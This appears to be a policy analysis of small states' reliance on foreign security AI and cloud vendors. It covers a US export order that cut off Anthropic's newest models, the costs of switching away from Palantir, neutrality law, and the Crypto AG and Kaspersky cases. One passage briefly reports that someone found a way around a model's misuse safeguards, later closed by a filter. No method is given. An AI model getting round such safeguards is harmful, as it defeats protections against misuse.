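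Thomas Daum, the German vice-admiral, was worried more about industry staff having access to the national database than about ownership. Großwald's *Bundeswehr Will Not Use Palantir for Military Cloud and AI Project* (2026) reports that he refused them access on 28 April 2026. He also said that Palantir did not meet key requirements for the German military's planned cloud and AI project. The decision not to use Palantir covers only that project, so it does not affect the German state police forces that use the company's software or necessarily rule out narrower military uses.

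Großwald describes the objection as applying to foreign manufacturers' staff, but Desmarais quotes Daum as saying "industry staff", without mentioning nationality. Taken literally, this would also exclude a German company's engineers, and a European supplier would meet his condition only if soldiers or civil servants could run its system themselves. Daum also said "at the moment", so the refusal may not be permanent.

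Daum objected to company staff working on the system, and Palantir's statement about control does not address that objection. His refusal does not disprove the statement either, because he did not accuse the company of taking data or giving it to American agencies, and he presented no test of its software. Palantir could largely meet his objection with a version that German personnel install, operate and repair without company staff present. The German military would then have to find and keep enough people who can do that work.

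## Can a vendor or its government cut a customer off?

Yes, and if the vendor runs the service on its own machines, it can do so within hours. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude language models, switched off its two newest models for every customer after the US Commerce Department ordered it to stop giving foreigners access to them. General access did not return until 1 July. This is the clearest case so far of a cut-off, in which a vendor, by choice or on a government's order, withdraws a service, licence, update or maintenance. Software on the customer's own machines is harder to stop, and no vendor or government is publicly known to have shut off a small state's installed police or defence platform.

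### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days earlier. They share one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

The order was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a licence to export a certain item. The department often uses such letters to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). It can issue one without a vote in Congress or a judge's approval. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed this one and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience,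 as quoted in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Lutnick wrote that officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. The government believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the reported method was narrow and had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

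Lutnick's letter covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States and working for Anthropic, whereas letters of this kind ordinarily name particular buyers. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although the model never leaves the provider's machines. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had taken the opposite view of remote access to cloud software in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department the power Lutnick was using.

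The order may therefore have been unlawful, and an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it. The lawsuit did little for customers who needed the models that week. A company that receives such a letter risks prosecution from the first day, so it will normally obey the letter first and dispute its legality later.

### Why Americans lost access too

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time and took effect immediately. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A provider may know a customer's email address, payment card and rough location, but none of these establishes the user's nationality. Anthropic could be sure of complying only by switching the models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

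Customers who had rented the models through another company also lost them. LBC (2026) reported that Amazon's cloud business said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions". A police force whose platform used Fable for its assistant would have lost the assistant that night.

Servers in Europe would not have prevented the cut-off, because the order was addressed to the company, which could switch off its models wherever they ran. The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, argued in *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) that hosting data and computing power in France might help in negotiations with Washington but would not prevent a cut-off of American services.

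### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos. The list covered more than 100 American companies and institutions, according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026). The exemption included their foreign employees, so a Danish engineer at an approved American firm could use Mythos while the Danish government could not. Fable remained under the ban. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026).

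The United States refused Britain's request for an exemption, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). Britain is a close ally, and its AI Security Institute, a government body, had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release.

The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had added a filter against the reported method and promised the government earlier access to future models for testing. On 30 June the company was still discussing with officials how to restore Mythos to its foreign partners.

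A government can also influence who gets a model without issuing an order. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that, on the day of the partial exemption, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, first to a short list of partners approved by the US government. OpenAI described this as a short-term step. Foreign customers who are not on such a list keep what they already have but must wait for the new model. The EU had obtained an earlier version of Mythos about two months after the first American organisations, according to Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*. A two-month delay could matter to an agency that needs the model to find flaws in its own networks before an attacker does.

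### How European governments reacted

The European Commission said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". Henna Virkkunen, its technology commissioner, wrote that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (quoted in The Star, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*, 2026). Benjamin Haddad, France's minister for Europe, wrote that Europe could not remain an open market for technologies that others design, fund and control (quoted in Rennolds, *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models*, 2026).

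At the G7 summit in Evian, French President Emmanuel Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of advanced models, but criticised the order as "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026). He also warned that France would not buy such models "if overnight, you can just flip the switch". The National (2026) reported that German Chancellor Friedrich Merz hoped for intensive coordination with Washington.

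Delegates at the summit talked, mainly with Lutnick, about exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). CEPA, an American think tank, warned that access would then become a privilege Washington could grant or remove at will. Small states also have less say in designing such a scheme. None of the six whose purchases have caused disputes belongs to the G7. Denmark, the Netherlands and Lithuania can at least rely on the EU to speak for them, but Switzerland, Norway and Serbia are not members.

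The EU has had little success so far in securing guaranteed access to American chips and models. Roberto Viola, its most senior digital policy official, made this his main request when he went to Washington to sign a supply-chain agreement. He came back without even an informal promise, according to *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears* (Reiners, 2026).

### Was it a "kill switch"?

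Many European politicians described the order as proof that Washington has a "kill switch" for American technology. Reiners thinks their fears were overblown. He thinks the administration reacted hastily to a security report with the only tool it had, and that it could pressure allies in less self-destructive ways than ordering its most profitable companies to stop serving them. Shamir, an analyst at the research institute RAND Europe, thinks it plausible that officials wanted to block Fable for everyone, including Americans, and used export law because it was available.

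The published evidence supports the view that the cutoff was not aimed at Europe. Lutnick made no demand of any European government, and the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. But a customer can lose a service without being the target. European users lost access because of a disagreement between an American company and its own government, which they had no part in and could not have settled.

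The damage was small. Hardly anyone can have come to rely on models that were three days old, and Shamir notes that other models could do most of the same work. He adds that European public administrations have built cloud services deeply into their work, but not yet leading American models. A similar order in five years, against a model that half a dozen ministries use every day, would do much more harm.

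### Sanctions, use rules and a pause in intelligence

Sanctions can end a service for one person while everyone else in the same organisation keeps it. In February 2025 the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. American companies that serve a sanctioned person risk heavy penalties. That May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider.

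Microsoft has said that it never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned prosecutor's disconnection. These statements are compatible, because the first concerns the court as a whole and the second a single account, but they leave it unclear whether Microsoft or the court's own staff closed that account. Either way, the prosecutor lost a basic working tool because of American sanctions. The French AI and Digital Council reports that Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court who has been under American sanctions since 2025, no longer has access to American digital services.

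The council's other example is weaker. It says that Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in October 2019 after an American executive order. Adobe announced that it would close Venezuelan accounts, but before the end of that month it obtained a US government licence to keep serving them.

A vendor can also withdraw a service under its own rules. In August 2025, *The Guardian* and two Israeli publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. After a review, the company announced on 25 September that it had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. It said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's content.

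No government had ordered Microsoft to do this, and Israel is a valued customer and a close American ally. Microsoft's other work for Israel continued, and the unit had reportedly moved its data elsewhere before the announcement. Few people would object to a vendor enforcing a rule against mass surveillance, but buyers still depend on how the vendor's management interprets its rules, and managers may do so under pressure from journalists, employees or shareholders in another country.

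The American pause in support for Ukraine shows that software can lose much of its value even while it keeps running. In early March 2025, days after a public quarrel between Presidents Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky, the United States stopped sharing some intelligence with Ukraine and suspended Ukrainian accounts in a programme that supplied commercial satellite images. It resumed support on 11 March, after Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

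A command system running on Ukrainian machines would have worked normally throughout that week, but its maps would have lacked new American images and warnings. The United States had also paused arms deliveries, so nobody can say how much the loss of intelligence alone influenced Ukraine's decision. An army that buys an American platform and fills it with American satellite data depends on the same government for both.

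### What stops at once and what decays

The speed of a cut-off depends mostly on where the software runs. If the provider hosts the model, it can cut the customer off by refusing the next request, and every tool that relies on the model stops. The customer keeps its documents and can send them to another company's model, perhaps within days if its programmers have prepared for the change. The programmers will still have to check the new model's answers, because instructions written for the old one may not work as well.

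Losing a hosted platform is worse. In the smuggling case, the analyst could no longer log in, and the links from the phone number to the man, the van and the warehouse would be on the vendor's machines. The police could go back to the original databases, as the Danish police could without POL-INTEL, but they would lose their saved work and possibly the only record of why they had dropped earlier leads. Recovering it would depend on whether the vendor let them download it, and in what format.

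If a vendor stopped providing updates and support, an installed platform would work much as before the next morning. The analyst could log in and find the van, though any assistant that used a hosted language model might fail.

An agency cut off by its vendor would run into problems later. When the telephone company changed the format of its subscriber list, the connector would fail and new subscribers would be missing from searches. The agency's staff could repair the connector only if they understood it and had the right to change it. When somebody discovered a security flaw, the vendor's other customers would get the fix, but this agency would have to live with the flaw or isolate the system. An army would also be unable to exchange data reliably with its allies once they upgraded their software, and its image-recognition models would get worse as an enemy changed its vehicles and camouflage.

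An air gap slows only part of this decay. It makes unrepaired flaws harder for an outsider to exploit, but it doesn't fix a broken connector or update an outdated model. An installed platform can also stop suddenly if it needs a licence key that the vendor renews periodically. A buyer should find out before signing whether the software keeps working when a key expires.

| Arrangement | Stops at once | Decays over weeks or months | What the customer keeps |
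|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Every answer, and every tool that relies on the model | Little, because the service has already gone | Its own documents and instructions |
| Hosted platform | Search, link analysis and access to saved work | Any downloaded copy goes out of date | The original databases, if it holds them itself |
| Installed platform without updates | Vendor support, and any hosted assistant or outside data feed | Connectors, security, compatibility with allies and recognition models | A working search and its stored data, until a serious fault or an expired licence |

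No installed platform is known to have been shut down, but this is only mildly reassuring. Few small states have had such platforms for more than ten years, and an intelligence service that lost one might keep quiet about it. POL-INTEL kept working through the dispute over Greenland, the closest any of these platforms has come to a test.

### How a threat works without a cut-off

A government that can cut off a service can win concessions without doing so, even when a cut-off is unlikely. Suppose Washington wants a small state to drop a tax on American technology companies. Dropping the tax would cost the state €20 million, while losing its police platform would cost €1 billion in delays and emergency replacement. If the state's ministers consider only the money, giving in has the lower expected cost once they think there is more than a 2 per cent chance that refusing will lead to a cut-off.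 This calculation leaves out the risk that giving in will invite further demands.

In February 2025, news reports citing unnamed sources said that American negotiators, during talks about Ukraine's minerals, had raised the possibility of cutting off the country's Starlink satellite internet. Elon Musk, whose company runs Starlink, called this false. Ukraine kept the service, but its government had to consider the possibility of a cutoff whether or not anyone had threatened one.

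Ministers may also avoid a quarrel before anyone mentions software, which leaves no record. The June order probably increased this caution. Shamir wrote that it had shown every government who holds the kill switch and how easy it is to use. Fortune (2026) noted that American tariffs and the demand for Greenland had already made dependence on American technology feel like a strategic weakness.

A threat to cut off a hosted service is more frightening than one against installed software, because the customer would have hours to react instead of weeks or months. But the vendor's government loses much of its leverage once it carries out the threat, because the customer has a strong reason to find another supplier and less to lose by refusing the next demand.

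### What holds a government or vendor back

A small state contributes too little of a large vendor's revenue for the threat of losing its business to be much of a deterrent. The larger risk to the vendor is that a cutoff would scare off other buyers. Macron warned at the summit that American AI companies could fall in value if they switched off access like a light. Reiners points to a precedent in which fear of losing buyers changed American policy. In 2025 the administration relaxed its limits on sales of Nvidia's chips to China, reasoning that the limits would only hand the market to Huawei.

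American companies lobby at home as well. By that Sunday, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter against the June order, and DW later reported more than 170 signatures. The order also hurt Anthropic's research, because it applied to the company's foreign staff. Commerce officials said they lifted the order because of the new safeguards, so the effect of this pressure is uncertain. But the harm to American industry was a reason to settle quickly.

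Alliance interests protect some customers more than others. If the United States disabled Lithuania's command software, it would weaken an army that American troops might have to fight beside and give other NATO members a reason to avoid Maven. Switzerland and Serbia are outside NATO, so the United States would have less to lose by cutting them off, although doing so would still alarm buyers elsewhere.

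A vendor has its reputation to protect, and Microsoft promised in April 2025 to challenge in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. Such a promise may deter a weak or hasty order, but Anthropic obeyed the June order the same day, even though it called the order a misunderstanding and publicly disputed the reasons for it. A vendor's goodwill can shorten an interruption, but the customer may have no service while the order is being challenged.

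## Why is it hard to change supplier?

An agency that changes supplier has to rebuild much of what it added to the old platform while its officers keep working. Its switching cost is everything it must spend or give up to move. A customer is in lock-in when it cannot change supplier without large cost, delay or loss of function. Lock-in allows a vendor to raise its price. It also makes the threat of a cut-off more serious, because a replacement may take years.

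### Raw data and the structure built on it

Customers usually own their data, as vendors often assure them, but raw data is the easiest part to move. In the smuggling case, the police hold a subscriber list, a border log and a patrol report, and could probably copy all three to another system within days. But the analyst found the warehouse because of what people had added to those records. They had written rules for matching misspelled surnames and confirmed that the man in the list was the man in the log. If the police move only the raw records, they have to redo this work.

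A contract can give the customer ownership of the structure too. Fabrice Brégier, the president of Palantir France, told French members of parliament in March 2021 that Palantir owns the platform, but customers own everything they develop on it and can write it in open-source or other widely available code (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 48*, 2021). He said that a customer could switch "simply" if a better competitor or a French one appeared, and that Palantir had demonstrated this many times. His opening statement did not name any security agency that had switched.

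Brégier's argument is stronger for some parts of the structure than for others. A short program that puts phone numbers into one format may run on another platform with few changes. Screens, alerts and access rules that depend on functions in Palantir's software will not run elsewhere without larger changes, even if the customer owns them. Verfassungsblog's *Palantir und digitale Souveränität* (2026) warns that police forces can come to depend on a vendor, its technology and the structures that develop around that technology.

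### What the move involves

A new vendor has to connect the same source databases as the previous one did. POL-INTEL's launch was late partly because some old Danish databases were hard to connect, and a second supplier would find them no easier.

The engineers then have to rebuild the ontology. ChapsVision's platform cleans incoming data, removes duplicates and turns it into linked entities in a "knowledge graph", according to Journal du Net's *ChapsVision* (2026). An agency can try to import its old links, but the two ontologies may not match. If the old one had a single "associate" link and the new one distinguishes relatives, business partners and travel companions, somebody has to decide which type each old link belongs to.

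Analysts have years of saved work, such as charts, notes on abandoned leads and standing searches that raise an alert when, for example, a certain van crosses the border. They can save a chart as a picture, but then nobody can click on a line to open the record behind it. The agency must also keep the audit trail, the log of who opened which record and when. If a citizen complains that an officer looked her up for private reasons three years ago, investigators will need the old log.

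The licence price of a new system does not include the time staff spend retraining, which can be substantial. Suppose the Danish police replaced POL-INTEL, and each of its 10,000 Finder users needed half a day of training and each of its 650 analysts needed ten days. The force would lose 11,500 working days, or about 50 years of one person's work, with analysts accounting for more than half. These training times are assumptions, but they illustrate why a simple search box is easier to replace than a tool for specialists.

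During the changeover, the agency has to run the old and new systems together and pay for two licences, two sets of servers and two support teams, so every month of delay adds to the cost. Staff also have to compare the two systems' results, because analysts may enter a new link in one and forget the other.

The new product needs security approval before it can hold secret data, and the new vendor's engineers need vetting. Brégier told parliament that the interior ministry had cleared Palantir's French engineers, and a rival's staff would need the same clearance. The law may also need to change if the old product helped shape the detailed rules, as it did in Denmark.

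Finally, evidence has to remain usable in court. The smuggler's trial may begin two years after the analyst found the van, and his lawyer may ask how the police connected him to it. The original border log is still evidence whatever software the police use. But if the prosecution relies on the platform's analysis, the police may have to show how the platform produced the result and that nobody altered the data during the move. The safest solution is to keep a read-only copy of the old system until the last appeal ends, which may require a licence from the old vendor.

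Much of the work of changing supplier depends on the number of databases rather than the number of officers, so a small force pays more per officer to switch, as it does to buy a platform in the first place.

### The most an incumbent can charge

Switching costs let a customer's current supplier charge more than a rival. Suppose the rival charges *r* a year for a contract of *n* years, and moving costs *S*. Leaving then costs the customer *nr + S*, while staying at a yearly price of *p* costs *np*. Staying costs no more than leaving as long as *p* is at most *r + S/n*, so the current supplier can charge up to *S/n* a year more than the rival.

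Suppose a rival charges €10 million a year for a five-year contract, and switching to it costs a further €30 million. Changing supplier would then cost €80 million over the five years. The incumbent can charge up to €16 million a year before switching becomes cheaper, even if its product is no better than the rival's.

This assumes that the two products are equally good and that a euro today is worth the same as a euro in five years (no discounting). It also assumes that the customer pays for the whole move and compares costs only over the new contract. The ceiling changes when these assumptions fail:

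| Change to the illustrative example | Incumbent's highest yearly price |
|---|---|
| No change | €16 million |
| The incumbent's product is worth €2 million a year more to the customer | €18 million |
| The customer would pay €3 million a year to avoid depending on the incumbent's home government | €13 million |
| The customer discounts future payments by 5 per cent a year and pays each fee at the end of the year | €16.9 million |
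| The rival pays €10 million of the switching cost | €14 million |
| The new contract lasts three years | €20 million |

Discounting future savings favours the incumbent because the customer pays for the move at the start and saves on fees only later. Short contracts also favour the incumbent if ministers consider only the next contract. A ministry that accepted €20 million a year in three successive three-year contracts would pay €180 million over nine years. Switching at the start would have cost €120 million over the same period, provided the rival kept its price at €10 million a year.

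The incumbent's advantage can be proportionally larger with a small customer. If a rival product would cost a small force €2 million a year and switching would cost €15 million, the incumbent could charge up to €5 million a year over five years. That is 2.5 times the rival's price, compared with 1.6 times in the first example.

These figures are upper limits. A vendor may charge less because it seldom knows exactly what switching would cost the customer, and because it may want to keep a reputation for fair dealing. The formula applies only if a rival can do the job. If none can, the limit is the most the customer would pay to keep the function.

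### France's decade with Palantir

France's domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, first signed a contract for Palantir's Gotham in 2016 and renewed it in 2019 and 2022 (Molle, 2026, *French spy service drops Palantir in favour of French company, says Lecornu*). French intelligence officials regularly called the arrangement a temporary fix until a credible French product existed.

Laurent Nuñez, who then led the DGSI, France's domestic intelligence service, and is now interior minister, said in 2018 that he wanted to develop a French or European alternative to Palantir. Theatrum Belli's *La DGSI quitte Palantir pour ChapsVision et sa plateforme ArgonOS* (2026) reports that a public tender began with nine candidates and had three left in 2023. One of the three, a joint venture of two large French companies, dropped out after reportedly missing its targets. By late 2025 none of the French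 candidates had an operational system, according to The Next Web's *France’s intelligence service is dropping Palantir for a homegrown rival*.

In December 2025 the DGSI, France's domestic intelligence agency, renewed its Palantir contract for three years. The renewal covers integration and support as well as the software, and Palantir described it at the time as part of an effort "to support the transition towards French autonomy". On 16 June 2026, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced that ChapsVision would replace Palantir.

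The two decisions are compatible, although The Next Web found this sequence awkward. Palantir responded to the announcement by pointing out that its contract "remains fully in force". Landauro reports in *French domestic spy agency ditches Palantir for local rival, PM says* that Lecornu's office then explained that the DGSI would keep Palantir's tools until it could integrate ChapsVision's, "to avoid a capability gap". The replacement would probably take several years. France is therefore paying to run two systems during the transition, as the account of switching costs would predict.

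Estimates of how long France's DGSI will take to replace Palantir with ChapsVision differ somewhat. SOFX's *France Cuts DGSI’s Palantir Contract Six Months After Renewal, Selects ChapsVision* (2026) reports that the prime minister's office expected integration to take one to three years. In June, Baba Aissa's *Validée sur le papier, pas encore sur le terrain* (2026) described ChapsVision's product as proven on paper but not yet in the field. By the end of August, Journal du Net expected ChapsVision to start equipping the DGSI's workstations in the following months.

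The timetable could give Palantir an advantage. If the work takes the full three years from the announcement, it will finish in June 2029, but the renewed contract should end around December 2028. The DGSI would then need an extension while it still depends on the old system. Palantir could ask for much more than the formula allows, because without an extension the DGSI would face a six-month gap in its counter-terrorism work, with no rival product ready to fill it.

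The French case supports only part of the account. Switching costs can explain the years of overlap that began in 2026, but not most of the delay before that. The DGSI stayed with Palantir from 2018 to 2025 largely because no French product was ready. The case also provides no test of the price formula, because the authorities have not disclosed the transition's cost. Theatrum Belli puts the whole French programme at about €40 million, but that programme is meant to equip several ministries, so the figure is not the DGSI's switching cost.

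### Lock-in or a good product?

Most large software is hard to leave, as Palantir's defenders can fairly point out. The French parliamentary inquiry report *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d’enquête sur les dépendances structurelles* (Assemblée nationale, 2026) found the same problem in ordinary government IT. The tax authority still calculates taxes on IBM machines, which cost €4.5 million in 2025, and it traces this dependence to the 1980s. Its head of information systems, Tomasz Blanc, said that moving the old programs would require long projects and rigorous tests, and that this complexity limited the authority's power to negotiate. The education ministry tried adapting some applications to work without Oracle's databases and servers, but some of them became unstable.

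The inquiry also cites a survey by the consultancy Asterès of 54 companies and public bodies in France, Belgium and the Netherlands. Respondents' largest price rise at a renewal averaged 51 per cent, and 40 per cent said they had suffered from lock-in during the previous three years. Asterès warns that organisations with steep price rises were probably more likely to respond. The survey covers general business software, so it shows that vendors can use lock-in to raise prices but not that Palantir does.

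A state can change supplier if it has enough time. France's gendarmerie, a police force with military status, began moving to open-source software in the early 2000s and has since converted its office programs and operating systems. General Luzeaux of NATO's transformation command told the Assemblée nationale in March 2026 that the aim should be "reversibility" rather than total sovereignty. By that standard, a foreign product that a state can replace within a year may be better than a domestic one that it cannot replace.

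Customers may also stay because they like the product. Brégier told parliament that most of Palantir's customers extend their contracts and that its commercial contracts last more than six years on average, which he took as a sign of trust. But customers also renew when switching is too hard, so the length of a contract doesn't show why they stayed.

Prices would be better evidence of lock-in. If an old customer pays much more than a new one of similar size for the same software and support, lock-in is the more likely explanation. By Colbert's figures, the British defence ministry spent about £39 million a year with Palantir between April 2021 and 2026, while the new contract in its award notice is worth £80 million a year. These totals alone don't show whether the ministry is paying more for the same service or buying much more of it.

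New customers have no old Palantir system to leave, so if they regularly chose Palantir after open trials against working rivals, that would be good evidence of its quality. An agency could measure lock-in more directly by moving one closed case to a rival's platform and recording how many links survived and how many days the work took.

The DGSI will soon have both systems at once, so it will be in the best position to compare them. It could give the same past case to two groups of equally experienced analysts, one on each platform, and measure how many true and false links each group found and how quickly. If Palantir's users did clearly better, quality would at least partly explain why the agency stayed with Palantir for a decade. If the results were equal, the agency would have good reason to think the remaining obstacle was the cost of switching.

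## Does buying foreign security AI compromise neutrality?

Neutrality law does not stop a state from buying software from a foreign company, even if the company's home country later goes to war. But the purchase can make the state's neutrality less credible, because other governments have to believe that it will not help one side. The damage depends on what data the system holds, who maintains it and whether the state could manage without the supplier.

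Neutrality law sets the duties of any state that stays out of a war between other states. Neutrality policy is whatever else a permanently neutral state does, in peace and war, to convince others that it will keep to those duties. A government can change this policy from one year to the next, and no international court will stop it.

### What the 1907 rules forbid

The main treaty on neutrality in land war is still the 1907 Hague *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers and Persons*. It forbids belligerents, the states at war, to move troops, munitions or supplies across neutral territory. They may not set up a wireless station there to communicate with their forces, or use a purely military one that they built before the war and never opened to the public. The neutral state must not allow any of this, or let anyone form combat units or recruit for a belligerent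 on its soil.

The rules on trade are much looser. A neutral state does not have to stop exports of weapons, or of "anything which can be of use to an army", to either side, or close its telephone and telegraph lines to belligerents. Any restrictions it does impose on these must apply equally to both sides. A companion treaty, the *Convention concerning the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers in Naval War* (1907), forbids a neutral government itself to supply a belligerent with warships, ammunition or other war material. A private arms maker in a neutral country may therefore sell weapons to a belligerent even though its government may not.

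All these rules concern help to warring states that comes from a neutral country or passes through it. None of them restricts what a neutral country may buy. The Swiss army could sign a contract with Palantir without breaching them, even if the United States were at war.

A neutral state's use of the system during a war could be unlawful. The convention does not mention intelligence, but lawyers generally think a government takes sides if it deliberately passes military intelligence to one belligerent. If a vendor secretly copied the data, the neutral state could fairly argue that it had not allowed this. That defence would no longer hold if the government found out and did nothing.

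Servers are harder to fit into rules written for the telegraph. A data centre near Zurich that only relayed orders to American forces would closely resemble the forbidden military wireless station, while one that sold storage to any paying customer would be more like a public telegraph line. Many data centres serve both armies and ordinary businesses, and states have not agreed on a newer treaty that would settle how to treat them.

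On the usual view, a permanently neutral state has a duty even in peacetime to avoid commitments that would prevent it from staying neutral in a later war, such as joining an alliance or hosting a foreign base. An ordinary software licence contains no such commitment, but an agreement to keep sending radar data to an alliance's command system during a war could well contain one.

### How a lawful purchase can weaken trust

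Neutrality protects a country only as long as the belligerents believe in it. A general who thinks a neutral country's radar data is reaching his enemy has a reason to jam the radar, hack it or bomb it, whatever the treaties require. Because he cannot inspect the country's servers, he has to judge from outside evidence, such as who supplied the software, whose engineers maintain it and which foreign networks it exchanges data with.

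A belligerent would have most reason to suspect a neutral state whose security AI had an open data connection to the belligerent's enemy. A remote maintenance link is weaker evidence because it may carry only error reports, but the belligerent cannot tell from outside. The belligerent may also worry about dependence even when no data leaves the neutral state. If the neutral state cannot run its air defence without updates from the enemy's country, the belligerent may expect it to comply when that country asks for a favour.

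The neutral state would find such a suspicion hard to disprove. It could invite the general's experts to examine the system, but they would then learn its weaknesses. Buying from rival blocs would not easily solve the problem either. Serbia is militarily neutral and has Huawei cameras in its capital. Adding an American platform to search the cameras' images would not make Serbia safer from foreign access, and might give two governments a way to the data instead of one.

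Software is only one factor in how foreign governments judge a state's neutrality, and probably a minor one. In August 2022, Russia declared that Switzerland was no longer neutral because it had adopted the EU's sanctions, and refused to let it represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow. The Swiss army had no Palantir software at the time, and its refusals to buy it had earned no visible credit in Moscow. The policy argument against buying such software is therefore stronger for a neutral state that both sides still trust.

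### A neutral's radar in somebody else's war

Suppose Country A and Country B are at war, and a neutral state borders B. The neutral state's radars can follow aircraft up to 400 kilometres away. A company from Country A supplied the platform that combines the radar tracks with flight plans and transponder signals. The platform's AI model labels each track as an airliner, a fighter or a drone.

On the first day of the war, the neutral state closes its airspace to both sides' military aircraft, as Switzerland did in 2003 to American and British flights connected with the invasion of Iraq. It needs the platform to enforce the ban. But the radars also detect B's fighters taking off from bases inside B, and A's air force would very much like to have that data.

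If the platform runs in the vendor's cloud, B would have good reason to treat the neutral's radars as part of A's war effort. If it runs in the neutral's own bunker, the neutral can reassure B by cutting the maintenance link, but the AI model may then fail to recognise new drones that both sides introduce during the war. An air-gapped system would give B the least reason to complain, although B might still worry about what the last update contained.

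Now A asks the neutral to let a military cargo plane through, just once. Nobody mentions the software, but the neutral's ministers know that the licence expires in four months. If they agree, they breach the convention, and B may conclude that A controls them. If they refuse and A stops the vendor from renewing the licence, they may no longer be able to see who is entering their airspace, and so be unable to do their duty to keep both armies out.

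That duty also gives a neutral state a reason to buy the best product. A state that rejected the leading system and missed half the drones crossing its territory would be no more credible as a neutral than one whose system had a suspicious maintenance link. For air surveillance, ministers have to weigh how much better the foreign system is against how long the state could run it without the vendor's help.

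### Crypto AG and the Swiss inquiry

The best-known case of a compromised security vendor in a neutral country is Crypto AG, a maker of cipher machines based near Zug, Switzerland. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company through a foundation in Liechtenstein. The BND sold its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018. *The Washington Post* and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed the full story in February 2020.

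A cipher machine scrambles a message using a fixed mathematical procedure that only someone with the right key should be able to reverse. The owners had the company weaken this procedure in many of the machines it exported. Those machines seemed to work normally, but American and German codebreakers could recover the messages with manageable effort. More than 100 governments bought from the company over the years, partly because it was based in Switzerland.

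Some of those customers were at war or close to it. Argentina used Crypto AG machines during the Falklands War of 1982, and the United States reportedly passed intelligence from the decrypted messages to Britain. In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, one of the company's salesmen, and held him for nine months on suspicion of spying, though he apparently knew nothing about the company's owners.

The Control Delegation, a parliamentary committee that supervises the Swiss intelligence services, reported in November 2020 that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since 1993 that the company belonged to foreign services and was exporting weak machines. The Swiss service later used this knowledge to gather intelligence abroad, with the Americans' agreement. The delegation considered this cooperation lawful but criticised the service for not informing the responsible ministers until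 2019. It concluded that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for what the company had done.

This finding was embarrassing for a host country that wants other governments to trust it, but lasting damage is hard to detect. In June 2022, Switzerland won its first seat on the UN Security Council with the votes of 187 of the 190 countries voting. Many of those 187 had presumably been Crypto AG customers. Governments may have been angry but kept quiet, or they may have assumed that every country spies.

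This affair shows that a vendor's nationality can mislead buyers. The company was Swiss, but knowing that would not have told the more than 100 governments that bought from it that it was compromised. A neutral state that buys only from companies at home or in other neutral states still has to find out who owns them and who writes the code. Because Switzerland was the vendor's host, the case does not show what happens to a neutral state that buys from a compromised company.

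### A Russian supplier to Swiss intelligence

More recently, Switzerland's intelligence service relied on a supplier from a country at war. Its cyber team worked with Kaspersky, a Russian security company that Swissinfo describes as "essential" for the service. The team operated separately from the rest of the service, with its own IT infrastructure and hacking devices it built itself. Between 2015 and 2020 it was very good at investigating cyberattacks, and foreign partner services thought highly of it. By 2015, Russia had already annexed Crimea and was supporting a war in eastern Ukraine.

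In 2025 SRF reported, citing confidential documents, that information had allegedly reached Russian military intelligence through Kaspersky and that partner services had threatened to stop cooperating with Switzerland. Defence minister Martin Pfister ordered an external inquiry, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss defence minister launches probe into alleged spy links with Russia*. The article treats Kaspersky's links with the Kremlin as speculation and notes that several governments had rejected the company's products for years.

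If SRF's account is right, the Swiss service faced losing intelligence from its partners over a suspicion that nobody had publicly proved. Like the general in the radar example, those partners were judging Switzerland by what they knew about the supplier. The case also supports the reason for buying foreign products, because by all accounts the team did its work well.

### Palantir's office in Zurich

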